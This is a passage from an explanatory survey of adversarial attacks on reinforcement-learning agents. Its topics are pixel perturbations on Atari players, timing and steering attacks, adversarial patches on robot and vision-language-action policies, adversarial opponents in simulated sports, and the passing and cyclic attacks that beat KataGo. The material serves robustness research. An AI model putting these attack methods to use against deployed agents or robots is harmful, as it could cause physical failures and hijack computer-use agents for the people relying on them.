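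Random noise did much less harm than adversarial changes, as it does with image classifiers. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on an A3C player of Pong, while the fast gradient sign method worked with changes of 0.001.

Later attacks could take a player from a perfect score to the worst possible one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used ten gradient steps instead of one and changed each pixel by at most 1/255, a single shade. They also trained more robust players by penalizing them whenever an allowed change to the frame could alter the preferred action. The table gives average scores. Pong scores range from −21, when the player loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

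| Game | Ordinary DQN, no attack | Ordinary DQN, attacked | Robust DQN, no attack | Robust DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

For Pong and Freeway, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that no change within the limit would alter any of the robust player's actions. Simply including attacked frames in training had not worked. A Pong player trained that way scored only 10 without an attack and still lost every point under one.

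The guarantee covers only changes of one shade per pixel. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this limit and used an image generator to draw plausible false frames that show a different situation. One defended Freeway player still scored 29 when the attacker could change each pixel by 15 shades, but only 11 when it saw false frames. In Pong, the false frames made all the defended players lose nearly every point. In a driving simulator, the same method erased the pedestrians from a crosswalk. A person who saw only that picture would have driven on too, so although these results matter for security, they show little about what the players had learned.

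### Transfer between players

Transfer of attacks between models was harder to predict for game-playing agents than for image classifiers. Classifiers often learn from the same collection of pictures, whereas an agent's own moves determine which frames it sees during training. Two agents that start with different random weights may therefore see quite different frames and learn to detect different features.

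Huang and colleagues built attacks on one player and tried them on others trained on the same game. The attacks did less damage to another player trained with the same algorithm than to the original target, and less still to one trained with a different algorithm. But in most games, even attacks transferred between algorithms lowered the score significantly, particularly with a larger ε. Large changes to a few pixels transferred best, and for most games and algorithms they worked almost as well as attacks built for the player itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also reports that attacks designed for DQN remained effective against two other algorithms.

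So the weakness doesn't come from chance features of one training run. However, Huang and colleagues' players all had the same convolutional design, so these results don't rule out the design as the cause. Transfer is also easier here than for DeepSpeech, because wrong moves of any kind can lower the score.

### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues altered every frame. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues argued that this makes detection more likely and wastes effort, because many moves in a game hardly matter. In their Pong example, an attack at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the score. An attack at step 84, as the ball approached, made the player miss by moving down instead of up.

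To find the important moments, they used the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

where s is the current situation and the maximum and minimum are over all actions a. If a policy gives up, stay and down probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%, then c is 0.03 and the choice is nearly indifferent. If the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, then c is 0.88, and a wrong move will probably be costly. The attacker waits until c exceeds a chosen threshold, then alters the frame so that the player takes the action it likes least.

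Lin and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C players of five games and found that, on average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. Kos and Song found something similar in Pong by attacking only when the player's estimate of its future reward was high. This altered about 120 frames per game and was much more effective than altering every tenth frame, which altered about 125. They also found that the attacker could calculate a change once and reuse it for the next nine frames without losing effectiveness.

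An attacker can also try to steer the player towards a particular situation. To do this, Lin and colleagues trained a separate network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target and uses them to find better ones. The attacker then alters the current frame so that the player takes the first action of the best sequence. After the player moves, the attacker plans again from the new situation. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70% of the time. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were chosen at random, so the experiment did not show that an attacker could steer the player into a disastrous situation.

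The timing results show that errors do not always build up, since a Pong player can recover from a wrong move while the ball is far away. In other tasks, a short attack can do lasting damage. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose policy takes camera images and a written instruction. They inserted an adversarial patch into the images and removed it after about two seconds of effective attack. The robot then completed its task in only 36% of cases. When they instead added random errors of the same size to the robot's movements, it finished in 90% of cases, and in 87% when the errors always pointed in the same direction. The patch had therefore not only made the robot's movements inaccurate but also led it into situations from which the policy could not recover.

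### A weak test of whether the problem is specific to vision

The Atari results provide little evidence about whether the weakness is specific to vision, because the players still process images with convolutional layers. The experiments do show that errors in perception can make a player lose the game, even when the attacker leaves most frames unchanged.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a better test of the input version. They attacked policies for simulated robots that receive a list of measurements instead of a picture. One walking robot had only 17 inputs. It scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 with random noise, but 914 under their strongest attack of the same size. An attacker therefore doesn't need thousands of pixels, although all 17 values were continuous and the attacker could change them all at once. Another of their attacks, which looked for the largest change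 in the robot's action, lowered the score only to 4,469, so a tester who tried only that one might have concluded that the policy was robust.

The capability version does worse on the Atari evidence. Lin and colleagues describe agents as better than people at Pong, and Zhang and colleagues' ordinary player won every point until they attacked it, so its skill did not protect it. Pong is a very simple game, and in most of Lin and colleagues' games A3C, the stronger algorithm in general, produced more robust players than DQN. A defender of the capability version can cite both points, but the second compares only two algorithms, and Pong was an exception to it. Zhang and colleagues' robust player was no better at Pong than the ordinary one, yet its score did not drop under the same attack. This suggests that its robustness came from training aimed at that kind of attack, much as Christiano had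 expected for image classifiers.

### Who can edit what an agent sees?

Adam Gleave, an AI researcher then at Berkeley, raised a practical objection to these attacks in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP. An attacker cannot normally add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensor, and for anyone with that much control "there's much easier ways of breaking the robot". The objection applies especially to Huang and colleagues' smallest changes, which are too small for an 8-bit image to record. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program, just before they reach the network. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) tried to make the threat model more realistic by using a constant change instead of calculating a new one for each observation, but their attacker still had to edit what the agent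 saw.

The objection concerns the danger of the attacks, but researchers can use even an unrealistic attack to find a real weakness in the policies. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to study the worst case, which is that real sensors make errors. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because in their own results random errors of the same size did little harm to the walking robot, and an ordinary sensor fault is unlikely to match the most damaging pattern by chance.

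Some attackers can also change what an agent sees without breaking into its camera or screen. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a 25-centimetre-wide printed square to lie under an object that a robot has to handle. They built it using one policy and tested it on others, all in simulation. One of those others completed 99% of its tasks without a patch, 92% with a random patch and 42% with the adversarial one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, report that their patches also significantly reduced success on real robots. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These attacks are hidden in a desktop background or a picture in a social media post.

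These cases answer part of Gleave's objection, but the attacks still work through images. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a stricter threat model, in which the attacker is another agent in the same environment and can affect what the victim observes only through its own actions. For instance, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot change arbitrary pixels in its camera image or make a building disappear.

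## Simulated robots: opponents that win by moving strangely

Gleave and colleagues tested this threat model in four simulated sports, each played by two robots. In two of the sports, the attackers learned to win by falling to the ground and writhing, without touching their opponents.

### Robots without cameras

The sports run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a football penalty against a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots wrestle in a round arena, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same sport with four-legged robots.

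Each robot receives a list of numbers rather than camera images. The numbers give the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints. The runner's policy is a plain network with two hidden layers, while the kickers and wrestlers use recurrent networks. None of the networks contains convolution. A humanoid opponent controls 24 of the numbers the victim receives, but it can't set them freely, because joints have a limited range and the simulator doesn't let limbs pass through each other.

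### Why self-play seemed to promise robustness

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained the victims by self-play in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. If the sport has two roles, such as kicker and goalkeeper, it learns against a partner that trains alongside it. The opponent improves at about the same rate as the agent, so the games are rarely too easy or too hard. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, also learned partly by self-play.

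Self-play should also make an agent hard to beat, since every opponent in training was trying to beat it. Game theory provides a way to measure how hard a player is to beat. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player breaks even against anyone who chooses at random, so those games reveal no weakness. But someone who always throws paper wins half the games and loses only a quarter. The player's exploitability is the gap between the average result that perfect play guarantees, here 0, and the player's average result against the most damaging opponent, here −0.25. A player who throws each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Two such players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can do better by changing strategy. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave,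 2020) explains that an adversary could not exploit a policy that played a Nash equilibrium, and that self-play is a popular way of approximating one.

Bansal and colleagues had tried to make their agents robust. An agent that trains only against the latest version of its opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones, so they picked opponents at random from earlier stages of training. In Sumo Humans, wrestlers that practised against versions from the second half of the training history won 63% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, compared with 25% for those that practised only against the latest version. The wrestlers also coped with simulated wind, which was new to them. One stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a robot that had only learned to walk lasted 179.

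In the same paper, however, Bansal and colleagues warned that after very long training, the agents adapted too closely to their particular opponents and did worse against opponents from other training runs. They recommended training several policies together as a pool, which produced better humanoid wrestlers. The victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had instead practised against old versions of a single opponent.

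### Training an opponent to beat one fixed player

The attacker takes over the opponent's role while the victim's policy stays fixed, as it often does once a company has deployed a system and doesn't want to pay for testing it again. This turns a two-player game into an ordinary learning problem with one player. If T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of what happens next when the attacker does a and the victim does b in situation s, the attacker faces

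T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the victim's policy π(s).

The victim is now part of the environment, like the floor. The attacker can play against the victim as often as they like but never sees its weights. The paper calls this black-box access, although it is close to gray-box.

Gleave and colleagues started each adversary from random weights and trained it with proximal policy optimization, the same standard algorithm used to train the victims. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of a game if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew. The reward did not favour strange behaviour. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and ran for 20 million steps, compared with 680 to 1,360 million for the victims. Gleave recalled in a 2020 interview on AXRP that he had expected this to fail, because an untrained robot almost never beats a competent one and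 so has little to learn from, but his co-author Michael Dennis insisted on trying.

They trained five adversaries against each victim and kept the best. The table gives the share of games the opponent won. Where there were several victims, it shows the median victim, ranked by how much better the adversary did than a normal opponent.

| Sport | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
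| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary curls up on the ground, and the runner often stumbles and falls without any contact. The adversarial goalkeeper doesn't try to block the ball, but drops to the ground and flails its contorted limbs. Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes videos in which the kicker hesitates until time runs out, falls on its way to the ball or misses it.

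In sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversaries learned to kneel in the middle of the arena instead. One wrestler fell while trying to tackle its kneeling adversary in 88% of matches, but against another wrestler the adversary won only 45%. Overall, the kneeling adversaries did only about as well as normal opponents, though they did so without trying to knock anyone over.

Gleave and colleagues scored some games differently from Bansal and colleagues, who had given a blocker no points for stopping the runner if it was lying down at the end. This made lying down a poor strategy for blockers in training, so the runner may have had little practice against it. But the runner lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to cross the line, whatever the blocker was doing, so being stopped by a blocker that was lying down still counted as a failure by the standard the runner had trained on.

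### What the controls rule out

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any opponent lying on the ground would confuse a robot that had trained against upright ones. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both were unlike the victims' usual opponents, and the random one looked much like the adversary, but they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. The adversary had therefore found particular movements that made the victim fail. The result is less clear in Kick and Defend, where these opponents won 30% to 50% of the time because the kicker often failed without any help.

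The next control tests whether the adversary was physically obstructing the victim. Gleave and colleagues blinded the victims by replacing the opponent's position in their observations with a fixed, typical starting position, leaving the victims' weights unchanged. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate against the blinded runner fell from 86% to 1%, while a normal blocker's rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary was winning by affecting what the victim observed, just as an altered picture works by changing what a classifier receives.

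Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent replication, reports that new adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. It reproduced the original blinding result only in You Shall Not Pass, where blinding protected the runner almost completely. Blinding made kickers and wrestlers much worse. These robots receive the opponent's position relative to their own, so replacing it with a fixed value amounts to giving them an imaginary opponent that follows them around. According to the replication, Gleave and colleagues had updated the value as the victim moved, which would keep the imaginary opponent in one place. The Safe RL Team considers that unrealistic for someone without access to the simulator's internals. That is a fair objection to blinding as a defence, but not as an experiment. Still, the evidence from blinding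 is strongest in You Shall Not Pass.

Gleave and colleagues also compared the activity inside the victims' networks during different games. They recorded 20,000 steps of activity against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it and used the model to estimate how likely the activity in other games was. Activity against other normal opponents was usually almost as likely as in the original games. The adversary produced the least likely activity. But the random opponent produced activity that was only slightly more likely, even though that opponent was nearly harmless outside Kick and Defend. Unusual internal activity may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't explain why the victim fell.

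Finally, they tested whether the attack depends on how many of the victim's inputs the adversary controls. It should if the linear argument is right, because many small contributions add up. In Sumo Ants, the opponent's body accounts for 15 inputs instead of 24, and the adversaries did badly. The replication's adversaries also failed there. But Gleave pointed out on AXRP that a four-legged robot is also much harder to topple than a humanoid, which has to balance constantly. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested matching an ant against a humanoid to separate the two explanations, but the victims from OpenAI had not trained for such a match. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the number of inputs.

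### The gaps that self-play leaves

The blinded runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, and the normal runner does better than the blinded one against an ordinary blocker. No single ranking of skill can explain all three results, so the game is non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors. Gleave had expected a penalty shootout to be mostly transitive, since a professional footballer reliably beats an amateur. Proofs that self-play converges on good strategies usually assume something close to transitivity. Without it, an agent can keep beating its latest opponent while becoming weaker against others.

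Self-play also changes both players a little at a time, so neither spends long looking for the best reply to a fixed opponent. If they share a blind spot, training gives neither an incentive to correct it. Gleave and colleagues continued training a normal opponent against the fixed victim, but the opponent didn't improve. Training an opponent from random weights did produce a winning strategy. The two original players had apparently settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy didn't help but a very different strategy did.

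Gleave's best guess is that the kicker learned to read the goalkeeper's posture. If the way a goalkeeper faces usually shows where it will dive, a kicker can learn to step the other way. An adversary that twists its limbs into an extreme version of that posture might then make the kicker step so far that it loses its balance. The kicker would then resemble Jia and Liang's reading models, which relied on a clue that was useful in ordinary paragraphs. But nobody has traced the kicker's failure to a particular clue, as Gleave acknowledged, so the support for the broad reading is weaker here than in Wallace and colleagues' work on trigger words.

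When the runner was retrained only against the adversary, it lost its ability to play against normal blockers. When its training was split evenly between the two, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, and the normal blocker's rose only from 48% to 57%. But the researchers then repeated the attack against this retrained runner, and slides by Gleave and colleagues show a new adversary winning 88% of games. It also won 76% against the original runner, which it had not trained against. Unlike the first adversary, it lay in the runner's way and tripped it. A person might trip over an obstacle too, so this failure is less strange, and the retraining probably did remove some of the original weakness.

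The experiments also show that a policy can have a good record in ordinary games and still be exploitable. OpenAI's team had tested these policies using the field's standard practice, and Gleave doubted that anyone would have found the failures by hand, because the adversaries don't look dangerous. He recommended training an adversary as a routine test. If it wins more often than it could against perfect play, the policy is proven to be at least that exploitable, but another adversary might still succeed where this one fails.

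### Newer attacks on robot policies

Many recent attacks on robots again target the camera, most of them in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a patterned sphere and placed it in the robot's view. The sphere reduced the average success rates of two such models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%, and nearly to zero in complex scenes. They tested it on simulated and real robots. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built patches without needing to know the model's architecture or which robot arm it controlled. The patches change the model's internal representation of the scene as much as possible and weaken its connection to the instruction. As a defence, they retrained the part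 of the model that processes images so that it gives similar representations with and without an attack.

These attacks matter in practice, especially those that work on real robots, but they add little evidence against the view that the weakness is specific to image inputs, because the models still fail because of an image. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) provides slightly stronger evidence, since it attacks the same kind of model through the wording of its instructions as well as through pictures.

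Attacks on the policies that keep legged robots upright are more informative, because many of these policies rely on joint and motion sensors. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes attacks by Shi and colleagues on leading controllers for four-legged robots, including some used on the commercial robot ANYmal. Shi and colleagues combined small changes to the robot's commands and observations with small pushes, and these sequences made the controllers fail even where attacks of a single kind had not. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains an adversary against simulated walking robots. The adversary trained for 2,000 steps and the victim for 100,000.

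In these experiments the attacker usually needs some access to the robot's inputs, so Gleave's objection to the Atari attacks applies again. It applies even more to *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), in which attackers forged a humanoid's motion-sensor readings and sent false commands to its motors. When the robot had no defence, they disrupted 30 of 40 missions. A person who falsely sensed that they were tilting might fall too, so the experiment mainly tests how well the robot's data channels are protected.

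A robot that competes with another agent is closer to Gleave and colleagues' victims. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game, in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Its policy receives no images, only 62 numbers describing the positions and movements of both players. Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The filter leaves safe actions alone and corrects those it predicts will lead to failure. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on, against current and past opponents.

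They measured exploitability by playing each policy against the others in a pool drawn from nine training methods. Against their policy, the strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against policies from the other eight methods. Adding the same filter to already trained policies made them safer but barely increased their win rates, apparently because those policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. In tests against a human opponent, the real robot scored in seven of ten attempts and defended successfully in seven of ten. The best of the four rival methods tested scored in five and defended successfully in six.

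These results suggest that training can make a robot much harder to exploit. But nobody trained a new adversary to beat the finished policy, so the 11 points are only a lower limit on its exploitability. Gleave and colleagues' runner had also been an even match for familiar opponents, winning about half of its games. The human played only ten games in each role, which left little time to search for a weakness.

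Strange movement alone doesn't show that a robot is carrying out an attack like Gleave and colleagues'. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) reports that robots trained in a tournament of tag often move oddly, and that some of these movements may exploit errors in how the simulator handles contact. Movements that rely on such errors might not work on a real robot. These errors probably don't explain the writhing goalkeeper, which never touched the kicker, but Gleave and colleagues' adversaries have competed only in simulation.

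### What the robots leave open

The results are hard to reconcile with the architecture version, since the victims had no convolutional layers. They are consistent with the looser form, in which deep learning causes the weakness, because all of the victims were neural networks. The input version would have to cover a list of 24 joint positions that the attacker can change only by moving a body. These are still continuous values, and many of them change at once, as a defender of that version could point out, but the changes are not small and a person watching could see every one of them.

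Another objection is that the attack is unfair because the victim never learns from its defeats. On AXRP, Gleave conceded that if someone could play chess against him repeatedly and erase his memory after each game, they would probably find a way to make him blunder reliably. So people may not be robust by this standard either. But a human footballer could score against a goalkeeper lying on the ground without learning from earlier defeats.

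These results barely weaken the argument that the victims lost because they weren't capable enough. The median kicker lost to a normal goalkeeper in 80% of games, and kickers sometimes failed against a lifeless one. Gleave called the robots "pretty good kickers, but they're not about to win the World Cup". Someone making this argument can reasonably expect better players to keep their balance when an opponent behaves oddly. The attacks were also tested on only one set of simulated sports, and only against victims trained by self-play.

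Gleave suspected that even the best neural-network policies would be vulnerable if they acted on the network's first choice. He was less sure about systems like AlphaGo, which also search through possible moves and replies before choosing. He said such a system would be much harder to attack because "you have to fool it even once it can see the consequences". KataGo, the program attacked in *Adversarial policies in Go*, combines a network with this kind of search and plays at a superhuman level.

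## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Lee later called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", as Tseng (2023) recalls in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is stronger than AlphaGo, and anyone can download it. Its strength and availability made it a good system for testing whether self-play also leaves weaknesses in very skilled players, as it had in simulated robots.

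### Stones, liberties and scoring

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two neighbouring stones there have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it is still on the board.

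A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules used here, each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in the main experiments). Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them, or play on if they disagree, but a computer has to score the board automatically.

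### How KataGo chooses a move

From a board position, KataGo's neural network estimates how likely each possible move is to be the best choice and how likely the player is to win. KataGo can play a move the network rates highly without looking ahead, which Go programmers call playing without search. Normally it also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its number of visits.

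To decide which move c to explore next on its own turn, the search picks the one with the highest value of

Q(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)).

Q(c) is the average chance of winning in the positions already examined after move c, and P(c) is the probability the network assigned to that move. N is the number of positions examined so far, N(c) is the number of those that came after move c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has barely explored.

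Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions. Sixty of them followed move A, which has an average of 0.60 and a network probability of 0.5, for a total of 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/61, or 0.68. Another 19 followed move B, which has an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.3, for a total of 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/20, or 0.70. The search therefore explores B next, although A has the higher average. When the search reaches its visit limit, KataGo usually plays the move it explored most.

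KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict which moves the search will choose and who will win. Because the search usually plays better than the network alone, copying it improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that, like any other player, could only place stones or pass. The researchers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. They adapted KataGo's training method in three ways.

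First, they replaced self-play with what they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a KataGo that no longer learns. The adversary trains only on positions where it is about to move, because it is meant to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Its network starts from random weights and is much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40.

They also changed the adversary's search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy. Against KataGo, this would predict the adversary's own moves instead of KataGo's. So at positions where it is KataGo's turn, the search picks a reply at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's network. On the adversary's turns, it uses the adversary's network and a formula like the one above.

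This method predicts KataGo's play well when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates its strength when it does. A more accurate version runs a complete KataGo search for every simulated reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that could require examining about 2.5 million positions for a single move, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster method.

Finally, they increased the difficulty in stages, because a player with random weights would lose almost every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start by playing against an early one. It moved on to a stronger opponent once its win rate passed a threshold, initially 50%. One adversary went through 28 stages, from an early network without search to the newest one with 131,072 visits.

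### The passing attack of November 2022

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, reported an adversary that makes KataGo pass too early. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against that network playing without search.

The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters a few stones across the rest, which KataGo dominates. KataGo passes while the adversary is ahead under the computer's scoring rules. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

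Suppose, for example, that Black, the adversary, has 100 points in its corner and 8 stray stones elsewhere. White has 60 stones, and the remaining 193 points form one connected empty area that touches both White's stones and the stray black ones. Human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and remove them, giving White 261 points plus the bonus of 6.5, against Black's 100. The automatic rules remove the stray stones only if no series of moves could capture White's surrounding groups. Otherwise the stray stones stay on the board, the empty area counts for neither player because it touches both colours, and Black wins by 108 to 66.5.

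KataGo could have avoided the loss by capturing the stray stones before it passed. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, with an average predicted winning margin of about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's small network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so the results weren't too difficult for a neural network to predict.

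Some Go players did not accept this as a real defeat. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, originally titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, argued that the attack abused technicalities of computer scoring and that KataGo would have won under the rules people use. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under many sets of rules, and that the set they used was at least as common in training as any other. The network also receives the rules as part of its input, so it should have learned to adapt to them. The researchers had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass its turn the way a human player would, so it was set up to follow the rules under which it lost.

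This answers the charge that the researchers changed the rules on KataGo. A person who knew the scoring rules would have captured the stray stones, so the attack also fits the usual idea of an adversarial example. But the critics were right that the mistake depends on how the computer scores the game, so it shows little about KataGo's skill at the fighting and capturing that make up most of Go.

A more serious limitation was that the attack became much less effective as KataGo searched more. A 2022 workshop abstract, also called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate of over 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". Wang and colleagues reported over 80% in another abstract with the same title. They later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches. The adversary then won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits,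 and none when it used 32 or more. With the more accurate search, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it wouldn't pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, they wanted to stop new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

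### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo produced a very different adversary, which wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. This attack was known by December 2022, when David Wu began adding positions of this kind to KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues reported it in the 2023 versions of their paper. They tested a network from before Wu's change.

In one game, the adversary played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits. It opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began building a small square group that most players would consider dead. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded this group, forming a ring. From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from the outside. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. An expert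 player on the team thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo missed it and could no longer save the ring.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. The results below are for the strongest cyclic adversary, which always used 600 visits, against KataGo without the passing patch.

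| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But 10 million visits is already far more than most users could run, because it takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

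Training this adversary took about 2,200 days of V100 computing, 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. Earlier in the same run, at 7.6%, it already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. An earlier version of the paper reports a 77.6% win rate at 2,048 visits for an adversary that used less than 5%, so figures quoted from different versions do not always match. Most of the computing went to running KataGo with a lot of search. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's number.

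### Why looking ahead did not save KataGo

Gleave had expected programs that search to be much harder to attack than those that play a network's first choice. He was partly right. Search defeated the passing attack, and more search lowered the cyclic adversary's win rate. But the search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network is wrong about the ring, the search may not reveal the mistake until it gets close to the capture.

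Wang and colleagues examined ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each, KataGo had one last chance to win. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

More search helped KataGo, but no practical amount made it safe. As the adversary trained against KataGo with more search, it learned to set deeper traps. In 25 sampled games against KataGo with relatively little search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

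### A circle of wins

Wang and colleagues tested their adversaries against people to check whether they were beating KataGo through ordinary skill, since a new training method might produce a stronger player with less computation. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both the passing and the cyclic adversary. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

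The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. If the adversary won because it was better at Go in general, it should also beat the novice. This pattern makes sense only if the adversary exploits a weakness that KataGo has and the novice doesn't.

A single measure of skill, such as an Elo rating, fails badly here. Elo ratings are based on players' results, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is rated about 4,500 with 512 visits, and it is stronger with 4,096. To win 97.3% of games through skill alone, an opponent would need a lead of about 620 points, and therefore a rating above 5,100. The top human player was rated 3,845 at the time, and the adversary lost to beginners.

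Circles like this also appeared among the simulated robots, but finding one in Go was more surprising. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Czarnecki and others, which argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so very strong players should mostly fall into a single order of skill.

Other evidence also points to exploitation. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of search did not help it. Its games also tended to end in a huge win or a huge loss, as one would expect from a player that gives up most of the board to capture a single group. Of ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits whose scores appear on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

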